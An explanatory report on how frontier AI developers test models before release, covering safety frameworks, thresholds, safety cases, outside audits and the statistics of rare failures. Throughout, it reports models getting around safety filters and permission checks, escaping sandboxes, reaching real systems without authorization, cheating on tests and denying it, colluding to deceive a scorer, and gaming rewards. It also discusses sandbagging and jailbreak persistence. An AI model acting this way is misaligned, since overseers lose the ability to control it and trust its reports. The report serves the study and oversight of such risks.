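# Safety checks on advanced AI before release, and who verifies them

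## What does it mean to check an AI system before it leaves the lab?

Developers of advanced AI test each new system for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior before public release. They then publish results and their judgement that the system is safe enough to release. These tests focus on frontier AI, the general-purpose models and systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the industry, defines this as no more than a year behind the best.

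A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, safeguard or practice meets a stated safety condition. A simple example is "this model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon." Most of the words in that claim need precise definitions before anyone can test it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example of how an AI developer does this. This published safety framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set threshold. The threshold closest to the example covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The novice here is therefore someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Help is also relative to what that person could have found anyway. When Anthropic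 asks experts to rate a model's help with weapons, a 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and a 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. The developer judges where "material" help begins on such a scale.

### From training to public access

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) makes the model's route to release fairly easy to trace. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards.

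A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Anthropic first trained the model on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. It then trained the model to act as an assistant with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. The developers saved snapshots during training. They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which are the measures that reduce harm from a capable model: trained refusals, filters, account checks and usage monitoring. Under the company's policy, a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions in light of the risk assessments.

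Employees use a model before anyone else does, sometimes extensively. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.1, as in heavy use within the company for writing code and generating data, though it was not available to the general public. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review for that model before employees could use it widely as an agent, meaning software that carries out long tasks with some independence. The review examined the model's alignment, or whether it behaves as its makers intend. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, staff from several teams ran about twelve assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behavior was discovered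 only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Mythos 5.1 also misbehaved at this stage. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, it worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off.

Formal testing overlaps with internal use. Anthropic usually tests several snapshots, then judges the release candidate in light of the trend across them. It ran most of the tests of this model in-house and also engaged outside evaluators. For the weapons question, experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because a model that refuses to answer will score badly whatever its abilities. Such choices are part of elicitation, testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold beyond which Anthropic treats scores as notable.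 On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221.

The next step is the release gate, the internal decision point at which a company approves a model, restricts it or holds it back. Here Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, which is nearly the opposite of the example claim. It released the model anyway, arguing that its safeguards and security controls keep the catastrophic risk in this category low, "but still not negligible".

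Executives make the launch decision, and outside evaluators supply evidence for it. Besides system cards for single models, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that assessment is adequate and what deployment may follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Both bodies must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that the company's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

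A release can also come in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the model's capabilities had grown so much. It hoped to offer the same level of capability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and did so on June 9 with Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class. With the 5.1 release, the general public got Fable, and vetted people and organizations could apply for Mythos.

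### The model and the system, what it can do and what it tends to do

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two systems that use the same model, with identical weights. The system a user deals with is the model plus the filters, instructions, tools and account rules around it, and these additions can make a large difference. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that when a user of Fable 5 asks about certain risky topics, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two sets of safeguards for the November 9 upgrade.

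This matters for the example claim, which is about "this model". Suppose a tester asks Fable for help with a pathogen and gets none. The tester has learned something about the product, but very little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the weights, since the thief would not have to run Anthropic's filters. Conversely, a high score for the helpful-only version does not mean that an ordinary customer can get the same help. Anthropic's position on its 5.1 release depends on this distinction. The company treats the model as able to give dangerous help, but argues that the systems around it make catastrophe unlikely.

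The words "does not help" are also ambiguous. A model might fail to help because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and refuses. The first is a matter of capability, meaning what a model can do, and the second of propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Training instills refusal, and a user may find wording that gets around it (a "jailbreak"), but missing knowledge is harder to get around this way. A developer therefore removes the refusals to test capability, but needs to keep them to test propensity, along with realistic instructions and tools. Instructions can affect the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's consumer website than without them.

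The two can also be hard to separate in a single test. If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its low score reflects a propensity rather than the capability the testers wanted to measure. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would elsewhere. Anthropic reported no instances of sandbagging in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, but in its policy the company makes no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

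### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish two kinds of checking, evaluation and verification. They define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organizations that run them. Giving a model virology problems and scoring the answers is an evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Verifying the virology result would mean checking whether the developer ran the test on the version it named, whether the reported score of 0.81 was correct, and whether the company left out runs that went differently. They use "assessment" for work that involves either activity or both.

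An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. Brundage and colleagues define it as a process in which a qualified person methodically reviews an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, and gathers evidence to give assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. In the frontier AI audits they propose, the auditor must also be a third party and see non-public information. For the weapon claim, such an auditor would want the test logs and the safeguards as well as the score. The auditor might also interview the staff who ran the tests and read the developer's safety case, if there is one. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under this definition of an audit, an outside laboratory that runs one good test has evaluated the model but not audited it.

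How much an outside evaluator can check depends on their access. With black-box access, they can query the model and see its outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluators today have black-box access. The confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, called its assurance level, depends on this access and on the auditor's time and methods.

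It also matters who does the checking, and older industries have settled terms for this. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes a first party as generally the supplier, a second party as generally the purchaser or user, and a third party as an independent body with no interest in the transactions between the two. Government has its own role where regulation is involved.

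Most of the testing of Mythos 5.1 was first-party work. An example of a second-party check is from June, when customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests and Anthropic printed a selection of their comments on its launch page. Such customers have good reason to find out whether the product can do their work, but much less reason to spend months on whether a stranger could misuse it to make a weapon. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped create the virology questions with images, which perhaps made for a better test. But the result is not a third-party finding, because Anthropic used the questions on its own model and reported the score.

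### Where the promises of outside testing came from

Political interest in pre-release checks rose quickly in 2023. On July 21 of that year, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised internal and external security testing, partly by independent experts, and public reporting of what their systems could and could not do. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that day that the pledges gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. These commitments are no longer current, and a new White House accord followed in September 2026.

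At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of leading developers backed cooperation on testing the next generation of models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's statement on one session, *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to build the state's own capacity for such tests, and the United States set up a counterpart. Four developers had agreed to give the British institute access to their models before release, but three had not yet done so in late April 2024, according to press reports cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

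A second summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, made company safety frameworks a common expectation. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its own framework to September 2023. At Seoul, sixteen organizations, including Amazon, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, each promised to publish one. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, they agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. They were more guarded about outside checking, agreeing to consider independent evaluators' results "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks like these later served as a foundation for laws in California,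 New York and the European Union.

The early promises established that developers should test their systems and write down in advance what would make them stop. They did much less to establish that anyone else would check the results. Leaving the work to developers has some advantages, since they have the weights, the logs and the people who trained the model, while outsiders often lack the access they would need. But Brundage and colleagues argue that even with this access, a company may fail to foresee how its own system could cause harm in the outside world, and it is under commercial pressure to release. Someone who reads that a new model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon usually cannot repeat the tests, so without an outside check they have only the developer's word for it.

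## What must a developer show before release?

Developers back their word with a written procedure called a safety framework. Besides dangers and thresholds, it normally describes the tests, safeguards and security for each threshold, checks on the model's own behavior, a plan for incidents, and who signs off on the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has nearly all of these parts. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. The policy is voluntary and commits the company to less than a quick reading might suggest.

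### Dangers and thresholds

Anthropic sets four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another, which is harder to reach, covers novel weapons. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who can do the work, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

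Loss of control falls under the threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and covertly enough to make irreversible sabotage plausible. Anthropic thinks such sabotage is currently most likely inside an AI company, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety.

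Automated AI research has the most elaborate definition. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles its earlier rate, plausibly because of the automation. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July Anthropic added that the threshold does not apply if AI tools merely keep an otherwise slowing field at its old pace. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

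Two Anthropic documents compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) illustrate this difficulty. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the research threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In an amended share prospectus the next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going. But someone who read only the card would have missed the more important judgement.

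An outside reviewer with extensive access may also disagree with the developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

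None of the four thresholds is about cyberattack as such. In the November system card, cyber has its own chapter after the evaluations for the policy (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to defensive cybersecurity work in April, so the thresholds are not the only thing that can stop a release.

Anthropic's policy does not specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Early versions came closer, for example by telling staff to use 1% of computing power for elicitation and to leave a sixfold safety buffer below each threshold. Anthropic dropped these rules in October 2024, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks and that nobody yet knew how large the buffer should be. Instead of relying on prespecified evaluations, it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. The change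 probably improved testing, because fixed tests go stale quickly. But outsiders cannot tell from the published scores whether a model crossed the threshold, because the company now decides this by overall judgement.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

Each threshold comes with Anthropic's plan for itself and a more ambitious list of measures that every frontier developer ought to take. Anthropic does not commit to following that list if other developers don't. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

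Anthropic promises to keep protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as a package it calls ASL-3. The package includes classifiers (separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs), access rules for trusted users who get exemptions, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for users of its Fable models so that it can monitor for misuse, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

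Testing a safeguard differs from testing a model because the tester has to imitate an attacker who keeps trying new things. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method that could find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on October 6, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. Hundreds of people had taken part in the bounty program, so this is a fairly demanding benchmark. But meeting it gives little indication of how many serious jailbreaks remain, and Anthropic did the comparison itself.

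Filters do not stop someone from stealing a model's weights, so the policy also covers the security of the weights. For known weapons, it recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft, for instance through central control over outside software and updates. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends roughly SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic's own plan for the research threshold is less demanding. It includes "moonshot" projects to explore ways of reaching unprecedented security, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development activities, which AI would search for threats.

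In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on everything than through theft. That may well be right, but it rests on an assumption about criminals rather than on test results.

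Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security work that nobody can confirm by using the product. From April, the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

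### The model's behavior, and tests that go wrong

A framework that addresses loss of control has to cover how the model tends to behave when nobody is attacking it. Much of the evidence comes from training. In February Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, apparently a habit from other exercises. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier snapshot. In April it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as allowing a model to pass by cheating.

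An Anthropic experiment suggests why such faults matter for safety. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that were open to cheating, then put it into simulated situations. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked simulated outside systems, and was willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. So a developer arguing that its model behaves well should be able to say something about the model's training as well as its final test results.

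The tests can also do harm. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

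It also asked every organization that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and verify this before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Testers should instruct the model "You should not access the internet" rather than tell it that it has no access. In July the models were falsely told they had no access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. Anthropic admits that its security drive in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

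Under Anthropic's scaling policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

### Who signs, and when an outsider must look

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say, but they have no separate procedure for exceptions. The officer settles questions of interpretation. If the company departs from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report, it must track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next report, which may be months away. The two executives propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company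 in a hurry would therefore have little need to break its rules, since it could reinterpret them, report the deviation afterwards or amend the text, though each of these should leave some record.

Outside review is mostly optional. Anthropic aims for regular public reviews of its Risk Reports, but a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Company leaders, the board or the trust decide whether the omissions are that extensive. The trust can also demand a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but it doesn't assess the quality of the resulting decisions.

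When a full review does happen, the terms are reasonably strict. The reviewers may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, the trust must approve them, and they see an almost unredacted report. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending the report, and it does not yet promise to wait for them before the board and trust review it. Under the policy's strict wording, November's announcement may not trigger a compulsory review either, because a "highly capable" model is defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold, and the company did not think Mythos 5.2 had.

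Anthropic's original 2023 policy made a firmer promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, as GovAI recounts. The current policy commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations, including when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or when all its relevant rivals can already show strong safety measures. The policy also allows pauses in other cases, and Anthropic has now used that option. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause applies to release, and in the essay behind it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

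### The other companies' frameworks

Other developers sort the same dangers differently. Their 2025 editions illustrate the range, but these documents change quickly. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked AI capabilities in three areas, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and set two capability levels for each. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needed adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could open up new routes and also needed safeguards during development. An internal advisory group made recommendations and company leaders decided, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. Anthropic can make a related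 argument about its competitors, but sometimes needs approval from its board and trust to do so.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered a wider range of risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Once a model reached a critical level, the company reviewed a safety case before launch. For automated AI research, this review also applied to large-scale internal use.

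Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model rated "high" and would stop developing one rated "critical". The same rating can mean different things at different companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and released them the same day. Meta's "critical" was also narrower, applying only to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe.

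xAI's rules were the easiest to check. In August 2025 the company set itself numerical limits, under which a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider with the same questions could repeat these tests. A precise threshold can still be lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK would pass. None of these four texts made independent review a condition of every release.

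### Making the case

Anthropic's current policy calls for "a strong argument" at each threshold rather than a checklist of controls. Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which starts with a top claim, such as "this release is safe enough". The top claim is broken into sub-claims that, if all true, would make it true, and each sub-claim is supported by evidence. Anything that must hold but has no evidence of its own is an assumption.

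Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes roughly this form when it deals with models that might work against their makers. It makes eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modeling is sufficient. Another is that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the particular training these models had, and the alignment assessment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely" if they fail for different reasons. Several could fail together if the models behave well mainly because they recognize tests, and Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is a questionable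 choice because Claude's own trustworthiness is in question.

A safety case would reword the earlier biological-weapons claim to be about the release rather than the model: "Releasing this model will not make it significantly more likely that a person with basic technical training causes a catastrophe with a biological weapon."

One way a developer can defend releasing a model is to argue that it cannot give a novice useful help in causing harm. This argument requires tests that cover the steps where a novice would really get stuck. Testers must have measured the most the model can do, with its refusals removed and good tools available, and the model must not have underperformed on purpose. Its scores must then fall clearly short of useful help. The argument also assumes that nobody will later push the model past that level by training it further or building better software around it.

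A single convincing demonstration that the model can give real help defeats this argument, even if the public version reliably refuses. The premise about elicitation is perhaps the most fragile, because testers cannot tell from a low score whether the model lacks the knowledge or they did not try hard enough. Anthropic could no longer make this argument about known weapons for the 5.1 model, but it still argued that the model fell short on novel weapons.

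The other defense concedes that the model can help and claims that the safeguards hold. Now the virology scores hardly matter, and a different set of premises carries the weight:

- Filters and refusals stop nearly all dangerous requests.
- The jailbreaks that remain are rare and slow to find, and the company notices them before a user gets far.
- Vetted users with looser filters are who they claim to be, and nobody else gets into their accounts.
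- Nobody steals the weights.
- The safeguards stay switched on, and keep up with attackers, for as long as the model is available.

The argument that safeguards will prevent misuse fails if someone finds an easy jailbreak that works on almost any request, or steals the model's weights. Theft does much less damage to the argument that the model cannot help, because the stolen model is no more useful than the public one unless the thief can train it further. For a model capable of dangerous help, Anthropic's safety case assumes that sophisticated insiders will not take the weights. If one did, the case would fail even if every jailbreak test had been honest and thorough. A good capability test also stays fairly informative after release because the weights don't change, while a test of the filters covers only the attacks known at the time.

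Developers often say they have several layers of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filters miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and the model fails to refuse 1 in 10. If the two fail independently, only 1 request in 1,000 gets through. If a trick that gets past the model also gets past the filters, the figure may be closer to 1 in 100, and the second layer adds almost nothing. A safety case that relies on layers therefore needs evidence from testing each layer with the others switched off, which an ordinary user cannot do.

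### Reading the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with the models on November 17, follows the same general order as a framework, moving from data and training to internal deployment and then to capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For these capabilities, it separates the evaluations behind a rating from tests that are only informational, so readers can see which results OpenAI gave weight to. A separate part on safeguards covers threat modeling for each danger, safety training and resistance to jailbreaks. The card also covers the models' own behavior, including in a section titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that much of any such card looks exactly as one would expect but has to be included in case something goes wrong.

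Both models received ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship, was also rated High for AI self-improvement, while the cheaper Sol fell below that level. Once a model is rated High in biology, its developer can in effect no longer argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities in that area, so the case for release depends on the safeguards.

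The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested part of that case, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on October 26, three weeks before launch, and received several variants of the same model: one with the biological filters off, one with neither filters nor refusals, and others with full production safeguards. The production variants refused every request in a test about evading screening, such as the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early variant with the filters off rarely refused, unlike previous models. The model's own refusals, one of the two layers of protection, were therefore nearly absent for these requests, and someone who tested only the finished product would have missed this.

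SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The testing led to a change in the model before release, but it is unclear how broad the repair was, since OpenAI knew by then which kind of request had exposed the problem. The public summary of the testing came out on December 2, fifteen days after the model's release.

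How much of such a card an outsider could check depends on their access. Anyone with an account can test whether the released product refuses a given kind of request, as far as the law and OpenAI's rules allow. An evaluator with SecureBio's access can repeat the biology tests on an unguarded version and examine the refusals separately from the filters. An outsider would need OpenAI's own records to check claims about internal deployment, the security of the weights, or the self-improvement rating, which depends on how much the models speed up work inside the company.

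Cards also tend to leave out what a skeptical reader would need to redo the analysis. Brundage and colleagues note that developers rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, or enough information to tell whether they softened or withheld bad results. Cards often describe tests by outside evaluators. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation organization. But the developer publishes the card, so a reader who wants to check whether it describes those tests fairly has to look for a separate report by the evaluators.

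## What can a test before release prove?

Even a reader with all of a developer's test records would have to judge how far the tests support the safety claim. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many doubts about the science behind such tests.

### From a danger to a score

A dangerous-capability test begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what help. For the biological-weapons claim, testers have to decide where novices usually get stuck. If they get this wrong, they may learn little about the danger, even if they run the rest of the test carefully.

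The testers can't let anyone make a weapon, so they then choose substitutes for the difficult stages, such as written questions about laboratory problems. A model that answers these well may still be of little use to someone who lacks the manual skill for laboratory work, and a model that does badly overall may still give a stuck novice the one piece of advice they need. In cybersecurity, the substitutes are closer to real attacks. Testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag.

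Next they choose which version of the model to test. A released product's safeguards can hide how capable the underlying model is, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), so a capability test needs the helpful-only version.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They write better instructions, connect tools, allow more time, let the model try repeatedly and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. The number of attempts alone can change the result. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Whether that counts as having the ability depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a computer can usually see which attempt worked and ignore the rest, but a novice with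 50 plausible answers to a biology question may have no idea which one is right.

A program that only checks whether a model submitted the right flag can produce a misleading score, because the model may have cheated. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 cyber tasks under three sets of instructions and examined each of the 1,518 records. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four cases an instruction against cheating led to more of it.

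Asking a model whether it cheated on a test cannot replace reading the test records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Finally, the testers compare the score with a threshold. Small differences, such as the 5.1 model's 0.81 against Anthropic's 0.80 in virology, can easily be due to chance. For example, on a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so 79% and 81% are practically the same.

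Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows much the same steps for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each danger it covers threat models, elicitation, outside testing and a comparison with what the company calls a critical capability level.

### What a failed attempt shows

If a model genuinely succeeds at a task once, the test has proved that it can do the task. Proving that it can't is harder, because the developer would have to rule out every attempt that anyone might make, with any wording, tools or further training.

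Failing to find a dangerous ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose there is an even chance before the test that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If testers would find the ability nine times in ten when a model has it, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would find it only four times in ten, the chance is still about 38%. The published score could be the same in both cases, so a low score means little without evidence that the testers' methods work. A developer could get such evidence by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether testers who don't know about it can find it.

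A test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model fails by a wide margin. If it fails even simplified versions of a task with good tools and many attempts, slightly better elicitation probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Developers could rely on wide margins more often when models were weaker.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Claims about safeguards and behavior are difficult to prove for a different reason, because the developer usually wants to show that something happens very rarely. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. When *n* is large, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

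After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one in 20 testers who each did 300 runs would still see no failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

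A test could easily have missed the rule-breaking that Anthropic saw in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored internal outputs. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test of 300 runs would find nothing 97% of the time. Behavior this rare is easier to find in everyday use, which produces far more outputs than a test, but by then people are already using the model.

Three million runs may be practical if each is a short question that software can score, but they are much harder to manage if each is a long task for an agent. At an hour each, they would take over 340 years in total, although a developer can do many at once.

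The bound also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If the scorer detects only half, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. Dreadnode's experience suggests that missed failures are a real concern, at least for cheating.

The runs may not be independent either. Suppose a developer reaches 300 runs by repeating 10 scenarios 30 times each. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 26%. Runs also aren't independent if the agents communicate with each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but in July roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

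### Real use differs from the test

The 3/*n* bound applies to situations like the ones in the test, but users' requests are not a random sample from the developer's list. People who want to misuse a model look for requests that work, try variations and share what they find.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, suggests how much persistence might matter. In its test of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attack attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.9% chance of success. If every attempt had that same chance independently, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 95% chance in 100. These are rough estimates, because some requests may fail however often an attacker repeats them, and OpenAI may close the account before the hundredth attempt. Still, the success rate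 for one attempt is a poor measure of what a determined attacker can do, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure.

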